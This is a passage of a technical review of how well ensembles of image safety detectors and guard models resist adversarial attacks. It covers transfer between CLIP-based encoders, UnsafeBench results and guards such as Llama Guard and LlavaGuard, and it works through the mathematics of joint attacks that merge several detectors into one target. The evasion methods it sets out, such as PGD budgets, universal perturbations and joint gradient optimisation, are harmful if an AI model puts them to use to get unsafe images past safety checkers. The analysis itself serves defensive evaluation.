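Malik and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that transfer is high within a family of encoders and limited between families. Attacks built on ViT-H cut the score of ViT-G, in the same family, by 4.5%, but cut the score of FARE, in the other family, by 6.1%. Within FARE's family, attacks built on FARE cut CLIP's score by 30%, but attacks built on CLIP had no effect on FARE. At 8/255, attacks built on FARE cut CLIP's score by about 64%, while attacks built on CLIP still had little effect on FARE. Common ancestry is therefore a poor guide to transfer if training has since changed one of the models.

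All four versions use the same language model, but sharing it did not make attacks on one version work on the others. Two VLM judges with the same language model may therefore still fail on different pictures if their encoders differ enough. However, it matters whether the encoders feed separate judges or a single one. When Malik and colleagues put CLIP and ViT-G into one model and attacked it with full knowledge of the model, the caption score at 4/255 fell to 18.1, compared with 93.2 for ViT-G alone in the same test. The language model received information from both encoders, and corrupting CLIP's part was enough to ruin the caption. With two separate judges and the any-flag rule, the attacker would also have to fool the judge that uses ViT-G.

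X-Transfer provides the most worrying evidence about CLIP-based ensembles. Huang and colleagues looked for a single pattern, with a maximum strength of 12/255, that would disrupt many CLIP encoders when added to any picture. They tested it on nine encoders that they had not used to compute it. OpenAI trained five of these, and other developers trained the rest with different data, model sizes or training objectives. The researchers measured success as the proportion of its normal performance that a model lost.

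A pattern computed on one surrogate reduced the nine encoders' average accuracy at classifying pictures by 48.4%. The reduction was 69.2% with a pool of 16 surrogates and 75.6% with a pool of 64. The pattern from the largest pool also lowered the scores of four vision-language models built on encoders outside the pool. Their scores for describing photographs in one standard collection fell by 28.6% to 64.1%. An attacker can therefore use the many public versions of CLIP to find weaknesses that most of them share, and then reuse one pattern on every picture.

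The budget is three times the one in Wang and colleagues' main test, so general damage to the pictures may explain some of the lost performance. The results also show lost accuracy on everyday photographs, which is different from passing an unsafe picture as safe. Even so, they make it doubtful that an operator can get much diversity by using different versions of CLIP. Huang and colleagues also noticed that the patterns reflected the encoders' training data. For example, encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures produced patterns that resembled them. This fits the idea that attacks exploit features learned from the data.

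Adversarial training seems to remove much of what standard CLIP encoders share. In Wang and colleagues' tests, attacks built on standard CLIP succeeded against its adversarially trained versions less than 1% of the time, even when each colour value could change by up to 16/255. However, those tests used only one surrogate, and adversarial training usually prepares a model for this kind of limited change. Huang and colleagues report that adversarially trained encoders were not robust to other kinds of change, such as a visible patch.

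### Which differences to look for

The evidence most clearly favours combining members that rely on different features. The lowest transfer rates came from pairs in which only one model had adversarial training, even when both had the same architecture. The protection is uneven, because an attacker who uses an adversarially trained surrogate can fool standard models far more easily at large budgets. Such a pair also has only one member that is hard to fool directly.

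Differences in architecture help against small changes computed on one surrogate, but are unreliable against larger changes or a well-chosen surrogate. Using several versions of CLIP appears to help least, because an attacker can compute a single change on many public versions at once.

It is unclear how much training data matters. Ilyas and colleagues' explanation suggests that it should matter a great deal, but none of these studies varied the data alone. X-Transfer disrupted encoders trained on different datasets, but these were all large sets of captioned images and may have contained many of the same fragile patterns. None of the studies measured transfer between a detector such as NudeNet and a CLIP-based detector, which differ in training data, objective and architecture.

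## How different are the available detectors?

An operator who wants an ensemble whose members fail on different pictures can't tell from the detectors' names how much they differ, because many share CLIP and some may have learned from the same pictures. In UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues compare the older tools in detail. Many newer detectors are vision-language models trained specifically for moderation, which add some variety but also overlap in new ways.

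### What the detectors in UnsafeBench have in common

Qu and colleagues labelled 10,146 pictures as safe or unsafe. About half were real-world pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of captioned images from the web, and the rest came from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. The researchers tested three VLM judges and five conventional detectors. One of the five, MultiHeaded, combines CLIP with five small classifiers that detect sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political content.

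They also attacked every detector except GPT-4V, whose gradients outsiders cannot obtain. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD), a plain attack in small steps like the one Wang and colleagues used, was the most effective against the conventional detectors. It could change each colour value by at most 0.01 of its range, or about 2.5/255. The last two columns of the table give each detector's *robust accuracy* under PGD, the share of attacked pictures it still labelled correctly. It had labelled all of them correctly before the attack.

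| Detector | Encoder or base model | Pictures used in training | Real pictures | AI-generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | CLIP | Pictures rated on a moral scale | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| MultiHeaded | CLIP | 800 AI-generated pictures | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Stable Diffusion filter | CLIP | None beyond CLIP's own | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| NSFW_Detector | CLIP | Part of LAION-400M, a web collection | 0.1% | 0.0% |
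| NudeNet | Xception | About 160,000 automatically labelled pictures | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| LLaVA | CLIP, with the language model Vicuna | Captioned pictures and machine-written instructions | 71.2% | 58.7% |
| InstructBLIP | BLIP-2, with Vicuna | Several collections, including LLaVA's instructions | 47.2% | 56.5% |

Five of the seven detectors use CLIP to process images. LLaVA and InstructBLIP also share a language model and some training data. NudeNet, which uses a convolutional network called Xception, is the only conventional detector without CLIP. That difference did not protect it from a direct attack, but it might still matter when an attacker alters an image to fool a different detector.

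Qu and colleagues conclude that detectors based on large pre-trained models resist attack better than a small one trained from scratch. But their average covers four kinds of change, one of which is harmless random noise. Without the noise, NudeNet's average on real pictures would fall from 29.9% to 6.6%, and Q16's from 41.7% to 22.3%. The CLIP-based detectors' remaining advantage comes from two attacks that damaged them less, and it disappears under PGD. An operator facing a capable attacker should treat all five detectors as equally easy to fool individually.

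The VLM judges did better, but their PGD results probably overstate their robustness. A different attack, DeepFool, reduced LLaVA's robust accuracy on real pictures to 45.8% and InstructBLIP's to 16.3%, and an attacker can use whichever method works. The judges were also harder to attack successfully because the attack pushed each one towards a particular answer, but counted as successful only if a second model classified the resulting text as the opposite verdict. Malik and colleagues' captioning test showed that LLaVA's encoder is not itself resistant.

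Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about output checkers. Some of the attacked pictures were safe ones that the researchers tried to get labelled "unsafe", whereas someone evading a checker only needs unsafe pictures to be labelled "safe". More importantly, the researchers attacked each detector alone, with changes computed for that detector, so the results don't show how often all the detectors would miss the same unsafe picture.

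### How many detectors cover each kind of content?

Detectors add resistance only where their coverage overlaps, so it matters how many of them cover each kind of content. Qu and colleagues worked out each detector's coverage from its documentation and training data. They scored accuracy with *F1*, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unsafe pictures a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

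F1 depends heavily on how many of the test pictures are unsafe. The last column below gives the F1 of a checker that blocks everything, calculated from the number of safe and unsafe pictures in each category.

| Category | Conventional detectors that cover it | Best F1 among them | F1 from blocking everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | MultiHeaded, Stable Diffusion filter, NSFW_Detector, NudeNet | 0.79 | 0.79 |
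| Shocking | Q16, MultiHeaded | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Violence | Q16, MultiHeaded | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Hate | Q16, MultiHeaded | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Political | Q16, MultiHeaded | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Harassment | Q16, NSFW_Detector | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Deception | Q16 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Illegal activity | Q16 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Health | Q16 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Self-harm | Q16 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Spam | None | – | 0.57 |

Sexual content is the only category with more than two conventional detectors, and the only one with a conventional detector that does not use CLIP. In every other category, an operator who wants an ensemble member with a different encoder has to use a VLM. The three VLM judges nominally cover all 11 categories, but Qu and colleagues assumed this coverage based on the models' origins, and LLaVA's F1 score on spam was only 0.05.

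The last column also affects how to read the scores. The researchers report that detectors recognise sexual content better than hate, yet the best F1 for sexual content is no higher than blocking everything would achieve, while Q16's F1 for hate is nearly twice the block-everything score for that category. The sexual-content detectors can still be useful, because F1 gives no credit for passing safe pictures. But an operator cannot compare these scores across categories to see where coverage is strong.

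Q16 and NudeNet are commonly paired, but they offer almost no redundancy. NudeNet handles only sexual content, Q16 handles the rest of the ten categories they cover, and neither handles spam. The pair's F1 over those ten categories is 0.665, compared with 0.57 for blocking every image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks defeat either detector almost every time.

Another test suggests that dividing the work between NudeNet and Q16 still leaves many unsafe pictures undetected. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran both detectors on six collections of unsafe pictures. NudeNet recognised 43.8% of the pornographic pictures and Q16 recognised 6.5%. Even if they never caught the same picture, together they would have missed nearly half, with no attack involved. NudeNet recognised nothing in the other five collections, which showed weapons, gunmen, violence, cigarettes and people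 hanging themselves. Q16 recognised between 51.6% and 76.5% of the pictures in four of these collections, but only 13.9% of the gunmen.

Adding NSFW_Detector to the pair would help more. It recognised 85.2% of the same pornographic pictures, and it uses CLIP, which NudeNet does not. Given these rates, between 29% and 44% of the pictures must have been caught by both NSFW_Detector and NudeNet. An attacker would have to fool both only on those pictures, however different the two detectors are, because each of the other pictures was caught by one detector or neither.

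Adding a second detector can also block many more safe pictures. For hate, an operator might back up Q16 with GPT-4V, which missed 14.4% of the hateful pictures in UnsafeBench, while Q16 missed 30.6%. But GPT-4V also wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe pictures in that category, compared with 16.6% for Q16. Under the any-flag rule, the two together would block between 42.5% and 59.1% of the safe pictures. These pictures turned up in searches for hateful material, so they are harder to judge than pictures from a typical harmless request. Even so, an operator would probably have to raise GPT-4V's threshold or change its instructions, and either could make it miss more hateful pictures.

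### Newer guard models

A *guard model* is a model trained specifically to check content against a safety policy. Meta built one, Llama Guard 3 Vision, on its Llama 3.2 Vision model (Chi, Karn and colleagues, *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, 2024). Its successor, Llama Guard 4, is a reduced version of Llama 4 Scout, and GuardReasoner-VL is based on Qwen2.5-VL, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). As their names indicate, LlavaGuard adapts LLaVA and ShieldGemma 2 adapts Google's Gemma. Xu and colleagues built their guard, SafeVision, on InternVL2.5.

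These base models come from several developers, so an operator is no longer limited to detectors built on CLIP. But detectors with different names can still share a design. SafeLLaVA, another recent guard, adds a safety module to the LLaVA architecture, so pairing it with LlavaGuard would combine two guards derived from the same architecture.

In *SingGuard* (2026), the Chinese technology company Ant Group tested several guards alongside its own models. Each guard received only the picture. The table shows their F1 scores on UnsafeBench and three narrower collections.

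| Guard model | Built on | UnsafeBench | Pornography | Weapons | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Llama 3.2 Vision | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 Scout | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Gemma | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| LlavaGuard | LLaVA | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

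All five detectors recognise pornography fairly well, so an operator could build redundancy there by combining detectors with different base models. For weapons, Llama Guard 3 Vision would add nothing, because Meta designed it to check conversations about pictures. Its "indiscriminate weapons" category concerns chatbot replies that help someone create chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons, so a photograph of a rifle need not break that rule. The F1 of 0.995 it got for this category in Meta's own test therefore doesn't show that it can detect weapons in pictures.

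A guard's results can also differ greatly from one test to another. LlavaGuard scored 0.92 on weapons in Ant Group's test, but Xu and colleagues found that a version of it recognised none of the pictures in their weapons collection. The two teams used different pictures, instructions and measures, which may explain the difference. Guards may also learn the policy they were trained on too closely. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) tested VLMs on matched pairs of safe and unsafe pictures under different policies, and found that they adapted poorly to new policies. Two guards may therefore disagree because they have learned different rules, so their disagreement is weak evidence about whether the same altered picture would fool both.

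The newer guards are also connected, less visibly, through their training data. Xu and colleagues built SafeVision's training set from LAION-400M, which also supplied NSFW_Detector's training pictures. They used a specially trained classifier to find possibly harmful pictures, then kept only those that four existing VLMs all assigned to the relevant harmful category. This excluded any harmful picture that even one of the four failed to recognise. A guard trained this way may miss the same kinds of pictures as the models that chose its examples.

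Ant Group's procedure has a similar weakness. Several open models labelled pictures for SingGuard, and the developers kept only the examples on which the models agreed. They added synthetic examples to fill gaps, and the labelling models were over 90% accurate on a set that people had checked, so the procedure did not simply copy one model's errors. But SingGuard's training data also included part of UnsafeBench. As more developers train on the same public collections and label them with the same large models, guards may come to agree even when their encoders differ, and a list of their components would not show why.

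Chi and colleagues attacked Llama Guard 3 Vision directly, using 100 harmful conversations that contained a picture. When the guard judged the user's text and picture, it missed 21% of the conversations before the attack. PGD raised the miss rate to 70% with a budget of 8/255, and to 82% with no limit on changes to the picture. When the guard judged a chatbot's written reply instead, the attack raised the miss rate only from 6% to 22% at 8/255, because the guard relied mainly on the reply. A checker that receives only a generated picture has no such text to rely on.

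The budget was about three times the one in UnsafeBench, so the figures are not directly comparable. They are still a reason to doubt that a VLM is resistant just because it is large or gives its verdict in words. Other attack tests of guards may measure something else. SingGuard's benchmark, for instance, includes writing placed inside pictures, shuffled patches and harmful requests split between picture and text. A guard could handle all of these well and still fail when someone computes a change to an image's pixels.

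### Do separately built models make the same mistakes?

Even detectors with nothing obvious in common could miss the same pictures. Large studies of language models suggest that shared errors are common. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a larger set of 349, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models with the same developer or architecture agreed more. So did more accurate models, even when they had neither in common, which suggests that choosing the best detector from each company may not produce a varied ensemble.

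Those percentages do not carry over to image checkers. A detector that misses an unsafe picture can give only one wrong answer, "safe", so two detectors that both miss it always agree. The relevant measure is the joint miss rate, which is how often both detectors miss the same unsafe picture.

Another experiment by Kim and colleagues addresses that question more directly. Twenty language models rated résumés against job descriptions, and the researchers simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked people at random. Some overlap in rejections is expected, since every employer should reject an unsuitable applicant and some employers would have drawn the same model. But with a gap this large, it isn't safe to assume that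 20 screening models judge applicants independently.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model answered wrongly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

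When only one model answers a legal question correctly, its answer is lost in the vote, because nobody knows in advance which model to believe. An output checker with the any-flag rule can act on a flag from a single detector, so an ensemble could still help in such cases. But the models all failed together far more often than independent ones would have. Fifteen independent models that were each right only half the time would all fail on about 0.003% of questions, compared with the 1.6% observed.

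There is also direct evidence that different image detectors have trouble with the same pictures. Qu and colleagues noticed that NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16, all trained on real-world pictures, often misjudged AI-generated ones that looked like paintings or consisted of several images in a grid. To test this, they took unsafe photographs that the detectors had recognised and used Stable Diffusion to redraw them as oil paintings, with the style applied at different strengths. They also rearranged the photographs into grids. All three detectors generally became less accurate as the style grew stronger or the grid finer, even though NudeNet does not share an encoder with the other two. The sample was small, with 17 photographs and 153 variations after the researchers removed any whose content had changed.

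Training on different data seems to counteract this weakness. MultiHeaded, whose developers trained it only on AI-generated pictures, had an F1 of 0.82 on AI-generated sexual content and 0.69 on real examples. The Stable Diffusion filter, NSFW_Detector and NudeNet all scored lower on AI-generated pictures than on real ones. The smaller share of unsafe pictures in the AI-generated set may explain part of their decline, but MultiHeaded improved despite it. MultiHeaded and NSFW_Detector both use CLIP, so two detectors with the same encoder can still have different ordinary weaknesses. Yang's pairing of fixed text rules with a language model also combined methods with different weaknesses.

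Measurements of shared error can be misleading if the labels are doubtful. The three people who labelled UnsafeBench agreed only moderately, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. If they marked a harmless picture as unsafe, several good detectors would pass it and appear to have failed together. The same problem affects the résumé ratings, where an unusual human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

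Detectors may share errors even when their training data and architectures differ, because separately trained models may be converging on similar ways of representing the world. Research cited by Kim and colleagues supports this possibility by showing that a mapping can translate one language model's embeddings into another's. If image encoders also converge as they improve, replacing one good encoder with another may do little to change which pictures are difficult for an ensemble.

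Detectors that represent ordinary pictures similarly may still be vulnerable to different attacks. Standard CLIP and its adversarially trained versions share an origin, but in Wang and colleagues' tests, attacks built on standard CLIP rarely fooled the adversarially trained versions. An operator therefore needs to know how often detectors fail together on both unaltered and attacked pictures.

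## What happens when an attacker optimises against every member?

When attacks transfer poorly between detectors, an attacker who has copied only one of them will have difficulty fooling the rest, but an attacker with full knowledge of the ensemble can optimise against all the detectors at once. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) studied this second kind of attacker in *Adversarial Example Defenses* to find out whether several weak defences add up to a strong one.

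They attacked three combined defences using two standard collections of small images. MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They drew 100 test images at random from each collection and discarded any that the classifier got wrong before any attack.

Most of the attack results so far have come from fixing a budget and counting successes. He and colleagues instead searched for the smallest change that worked, by minimising

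‖x′ − x‖² + c · J

Here x is the original picture and x′ is the altered one. J is a penalty that falls as the models come closer to misreading x′, and c sets the balance between keeping the change small and fooling the models. The researchers report the *distortion*, which is the length ‖x′ − x‖ when colour values run from 0 to 1. A strong defence would force the attacker to use a large distortion.

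### Three combined defences

*Feature squeezing* runs one classifier on three versions of a picture: the original, a copy with fewer colour levels and a copy smoothed with a median filter. It flags the picture as tampered with if the three predictions differ by more than a threshold. The two treatments are meant to complement each other. Reducing the colours erases small changes to many pixels, while smoothing erases large changes to a few.

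The second combination consists of a general digit classifier (the generalist) and 20 *specialists*. For each of the ten digits, one specialist learns only the digits that attacks most often confuse with it, and another learns the rest. The designers expected that no attacker could fool the generalist and all the relevant specialists together. He and colleagues required their attack to do this. Ten specialists cover any given wrong digit, so the attack had to make those ten and the generalist agree on it.

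For the third combination, the researchers used the any-flag rule to join three detectors of adversarial images that different teams had designed independently. Gong's detector is a network trained to tell original images from altered ones. Metzen's is trained for the same task but takes its input from the inner layers of the classifier it protects. Feinman's compares the values in the classifier's last hidden layer with those that training images produce there.

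The table shows the average distortion in each case. The last column gives the equivalent change per colour value, calculated from that average as if the attacker had spread the distortion evenly over the picture.

| Combined defence | Pictures | Classifier alone | Strongest part alone | Combination | Combination, per colour value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 | 43/255 |
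| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 | 2.8/255 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 | 23/255 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 | 0.8/255 |

The attack succeeded on every picture against feature squeezing and the specialists. He et al. give no success rate for the three detectors, but report that they could construct pictures none of the three flagged.

On MNIST, fooling the full feature-squeezing check took 23% more distortion than fooling colour reduction, its strongest part. On CIFAR-10 it took less, which should hardly be possible, because a picture that gets nearly the same confident wrong prediction in all three versions also fools colour reduction. The search against colour reduction alone probably missed smaller changes that would have worked. Rounding colours leaves no useful gradient, so the researchers had to restart their search from many random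 points, hoping to find a picture that survived the rounding. All the figures in the table are therefore upper limits on the distortion an attacker needs, and the 23% is a rough estimate.

He et al. describe even the MNIST distortions as very small. That seems to understate a change equivalent to 43/255 on every pixel. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) thought that people begin to notice changes to these digits at a distortion of 3.81. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, none of the combinations forced the attacker to make a visible change.

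A later version of *Feature Squeezing* (2017) disputes part of the result. It accepts that the attack defeats one configuration, but notes that the attack took about 20 seconds per digit, some 60 times longer than an ordinary attack. Its newer MNIST detector also flags images with a disagreement score above 0.0029, whereas He and colleagues had used a threshold of 0.3076. The altered digits had an average score of 0.209, which is well below the old threshold but above the new one. However, an attacker can aim for a lower score, and *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger settings of existing attacks readily got past the combined check.

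The specialists raised the distortion by 81% over a single classifier, but some of that increase probably comes from comparing two different kinds of attack. The attack on the specialists had to produce a particular wrong digit chosen at random, while the single classifier's figure of 1.38 appears to come from attacks that could produce any wrong digit. In the 33 cases where the chosen digit was one that the true digit is commonly mistaken for under attack, the average distortion was only 1.86. Either way, using 11 classifiers made the attack far less than 11 times harder.

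### Turning several detectors into one target

Fooling a classifier and three detectors sounds like four separate problems, but the any-flag rule makes it easy to merge them. Each detector returns a score that is positive when it considers the picture altered, so the rule blocks a picture exactly when the highest score is positive:

D(x) = max(D₁(x), D₂(x), D₃(x))

D is itself a score calculated from the picture, and almost everywhere it has a gradient equal to that of the detector with the highest score. An attack that lowers D therefore reduces that detector's score until another detector's is higher, then reduces that one, and so on until all three scores are negative.

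Besides evading the detectors, the attacker must make the classifier mislabel the picture. Carlini and Wagner had already merged a classifier with a single detector by adding an "altered" class to the ten ordinary ones. This extra class wins exactly when the detector flags the picture. Warren He and colleagues replaced the single detector with D, the combined detector. The result behaves like one classifier with 11 classes, so an attack designed for a single classifier works on it without modification.

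An attacker with access to every member can treat the ensemble as one larger model. This also applies to score averaging, where the mean is already a single score. Jonas and Evans (2020) proved in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* that if no permitted change can fool an ensemble that averages its members' outputs, then none can make every member give the same wrong answer. For safety detectors with a common threshold, such as 0.5, this follows because scores that are all below the threshold have a mean below it. The any-flag rule is therefore never easier to defeat than averaging at the same threshold, although it blocks more safe pictures.

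An attack can succeed even if one member has no usable gradient. In the combined attack on feature squeezing, the researchers left the colour-reduced copy out of the gradient calculation. They followed the gradients for the original and smoothed copies, and kept the pictures that passed the whole check.

An ensemble can look stronger than it is if the attacker merges its members badly. Carlini and Wagner attacked a defence that switches off random parts of a network, repeats the prediction and flags the picture if the answers vary. With their first merged function, the defence still caught 60% of the attacks. They then drew a sample of the random variants, attacked the average of their losses and succeeded 98% of the time. Even so, this defence increased the distortion needed on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, more than any of the other nine they tested. The attacker had to find a change that also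 worked on variants outside the sample, which is as hard as making an attack transfer.

### Transfer between the three detectors

He et al. suspected that combining the three detectors helped so little because images made to fool one also fooled the others. To check, they made adversarial images for each detector separately and tested them on the other two.

| Images made to fool | Fooled Gong's detector | Fooled Metzen's detector | Fooled Feinman's detector |
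|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The researchers conclude that images which fool one detector often fool the others. The two highest rates are poor evidence for that, because both concern Feinman's detector, which hardly works on these pictures. Carlini and Wagner had tested it on CIFAR-10 and found that it scored the adversarial version as more normal than the original for 80% of the pictures. Almost any altered picture will pass such a detector, whether or not the detector shares a weakness with the others.

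Without Feinman's detector, the transfer rates are 43% and 51%. The ensemble effectively had two working members, and neither was strong. Carlini and Wagner found that Gong's detector raised the distortion an attacker needed on CIFAR-10 by less than 5% and Metzen's by 34%, while the three detectors together raised it by about 60%. The attacked networks had different starting distortions (0.169 for Metzen's and 0.11 for the ensemble), so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the ensemble was a little better than its best member.

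An attacker who had copied only one of these detectors would have done much worse than the joint attacker. Images made for Metzen's detector could have passed all three at most 51% of the time, and those made for Feinman's at most 18%. The researchers could build images that passed all three detectors even though most images made for one failed against another, so a joint attack does not depend on high transfer between detectors.

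### Why low transfer does not prevent a joint attack

A simplified calculation shows how an ensemble can stop transfer attacks and still fail against a joint one. It assumes that each detector's score changes linearly as the picture changes. Suppose that *k* detectors flag an unsafe picture, and that a change of length *m* would get it past any one of them if made in the direction that lowers that detector's score fastest. Suppose also that the cosine of the angle between these directions is *r* for every pair of detectors.

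Write u₁ to u_k for the directions, each with length 1. A change δ gets past detector *i* if uᵢ · δ is at least *m*. Adding up these conditions for all the detectors gives

(u₁ + … + u_k) · δ ≥ km

The sum of the directions has length √(k + k(k − 1)r). Since the product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths, the change must satisfy

‖δ‖ ≥ km / √(k + k(k − 1)r) = m√(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

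A change along the sum of the directions lowers every score equally and reaches this limit exactly, so the expression on the right is the length of the smallest change that evades every detector.

With four detectors and a cosine of 0.2 between their gradients, the smallest change that gets past all of them is about 1.6*m*. An attacker who follows only one member's gradient lowers the other scores a fifth as fast, and so needs a change of 5*m*. If an operator tests this ensemble only with changes of length 3*m* computed on one member, every attack fails, and the operator might wrongly conclude that the detectors protect one another, when a joint attack about half that long would succeed.

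| Cosine between members | Joint change, 2 members | Joint change, 4 members | Joint change, 10 members | Limit with ever more members | Change following one member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4*m* | 2.0*m* | 3.2*m* | none | impossible |
| 0.2 | 1.3*m* | 1.6*m* | 1.9*m* | 2.2*m* | 5*m* |
| 0.5 | 1.2*m* | 1.3*m* | 1.3*m* | 1.4*m* | 2*m* |
| 0.8 | 1.1*m* | 1.1*m* | 1.1*m* | 1.1*m* | 1.25*m* |

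Even unrelated detectors make a joint attack harder only in proportion to the square root of their number, so making it ten times harder would take a hundred of them. If the detectors have anything in common, the benefit levels off. At a cosine of 0.2, the joint change never exceeds about 2.2*m*, however many detectors there are.

The pattern is similar when the budget limits each colour value separately. In the earlier example, the two detectors' scores moved in the same direction for 60% of the colour values. An attacker needs a budget of about 3.4/255 to fool only one detector, and about 17/255 to fool both by following only the first one's gradient. An attacker who optimises against both, concentrating on the values where the detectors agree, needs about 5.6/255.

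Low cosine similarity between the members' gradients helps a great deal against attacks computed on one member, but much less against an attacker who can use every member's gradient. Supporters and critics of ensembles can therefore both be right about the same system if they have different attacks in mind.

Real detectors differ from this model. Their scores are nonlinear, so the best direction of attack changes as the image changes. They also have different margins, and if one is much harder to fool than the rest, a change large enough to fool it may fool the others too. The ensemble is then no harder to fool than its strongest member. An operator also can't simply measure *r* and put it into the formula. Wang and colleagues caution that a cosine over the whole gradient counts every pixel, including the many that adversarially trained models effectively ignore.

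### When no joint attack exists

If two detectors have directly opposed gradients (a cosine of −1), any small change to the image that lowers one score raises the other by as much, so no single change can get past both. With more detectors, each pair can be less opposed. In this model, three detectors are safe if their gradient directions cancel out, which happens at a pairwise cosine of −0.5, and four are safe at −1/3.

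Detectors that flag the same unsafe picture seem unlikely to have gradients that conflict like this by accident, because they all respond to the same content, and a change that hides some of it will tend to lower all their scores. Researchers have since tried to train members with different weaknesses, but the linear model does not require the gradients of ordinary detectors to conflict.

A change that fools every detector may also exist but be larger than the attacker is allowed to make. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, showed that for any limit on the size of the change, it is possible to construct a set of classifiers that no change within the limit fools all at once. Finding the best attack is also computationally hard in general when the number of classifiers grows with the size of the image. These results offer an operator little reassurance,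 because the attacker can find the best change efficiently against a small, fixed number of linear classifiers, and in Perdomo and Singer's experiments a change that fooled every model often existed.

The failure of one attack does not prove that no joint attack exists. Jonas and Evans instead looked for mathematical proof that ensembles of digit classifiers can resist an attacker who knows every member. They could prove that no change within the allowed limit would succeed for 72.7% of the test digits with a single classifier trained to resist attack, 78.1% with two averaged classifiers, and 85.6% with ten. Their theorem extends this guarantee to attacks that must make every member give the same wrong digit.

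This result qualifies He and colleagues' pessimism. Jonas and Evans started with members that were already robust and trained each to resist a different set of confusions between digits. Such an ensemble can outperform a good single model even against an attacker with full knowledge of it, at least on handwritten digits. The proofs require so much computation that Jonas and Evans reported results only for MNIST, and simply running the same method on a large image encoder would not give comparable guarantees.

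Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, count how many altered versions of one picture an attacker needs so that each model in a chosen share of a pool is fooled by at least one of them. An any-flag ensemble is most vulnerable when that number is one for the whole pool, because a single picture then gets past every member. If the attacker needs two or more, no single version can get past the whole ensemble.

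The researchers compared three pools of digit classifiers. Models in the least diverse pool differed only in their random starting values. Those in the middle pool also differed in training procedure and data, and those in the most diverse pool differed in architecture as well. The most diverse pool required substantially more separate attacks at a budget of 0.05 of the colour range, and still required more at larger budgets. The count comes from a search for joint attacks, so it can only overestimate the number an attacker needs. Still, it is evidence that real diversity can hinder even an attacker with full knowledge.

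Training on shared labels removed some of that advantage. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took 20 models from the diverse pool and trained them further on 240,000 digits labelled by a single teacher model. Afterwards, it took fewer separate attacks to compromise 85% of the pool, although the models were about as easy to fool individually as before. Image guards that learn from the labels of the same few large models may have a similar problem.

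### From tampering detectors to safety checkers

He and colleagues combined detectors that looked for signs that someone had altered a picture, whatever it showed. The detectors in an output checker look for unsafe content, which is still there after the attack. This could make them harder to attack jointly, because each may recognise the content from different evidence. But the attacks in UnsafeBench defeated conventional safety detectors almost every time, so an ensemble of them would also have individually weak members.

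The three detectors also protected one fixed classifier, and two of them took their input from its internal layers, so a change that disturbed those layers could affect both. Safety detectors with separate encoders have less in common, so the 2017 result may underestimate how much they would slow an attacker down. This reasoning does not apply to an ensemble whose members all use CLIP.

Today's larger images favour the attacker because they leave far more room to find a change that fools every member. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 colour values, while a 224 by 224 pixel image contains 49 times as many. Carlini and Wagner warn specifically against judging a defence by its results on MNIST. Feinman's detector was among the most effective they tested on MNIST's handwritten digits but was useless on CIFAR-10.

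He et al. also gave their attacker complete access, including control over every pixel. A user of a hosted generator has much less access, but approximate knowledge of a detector can sometimes be enough. When Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of one tampering detector on separate data, 98% of the attacks computed on the copy worked on the original.

*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the situation of an output checker. It tests attacks on seven detectors that distinguish AI-generated pictures from real ones, using pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. Three of the detectors use CLIP and four are convolutional networks. Each detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random AI-generated picture above a random real one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a complete reversal. At a budget of 16/255, attacking each detector directly reduced its score to 0.05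 or less.

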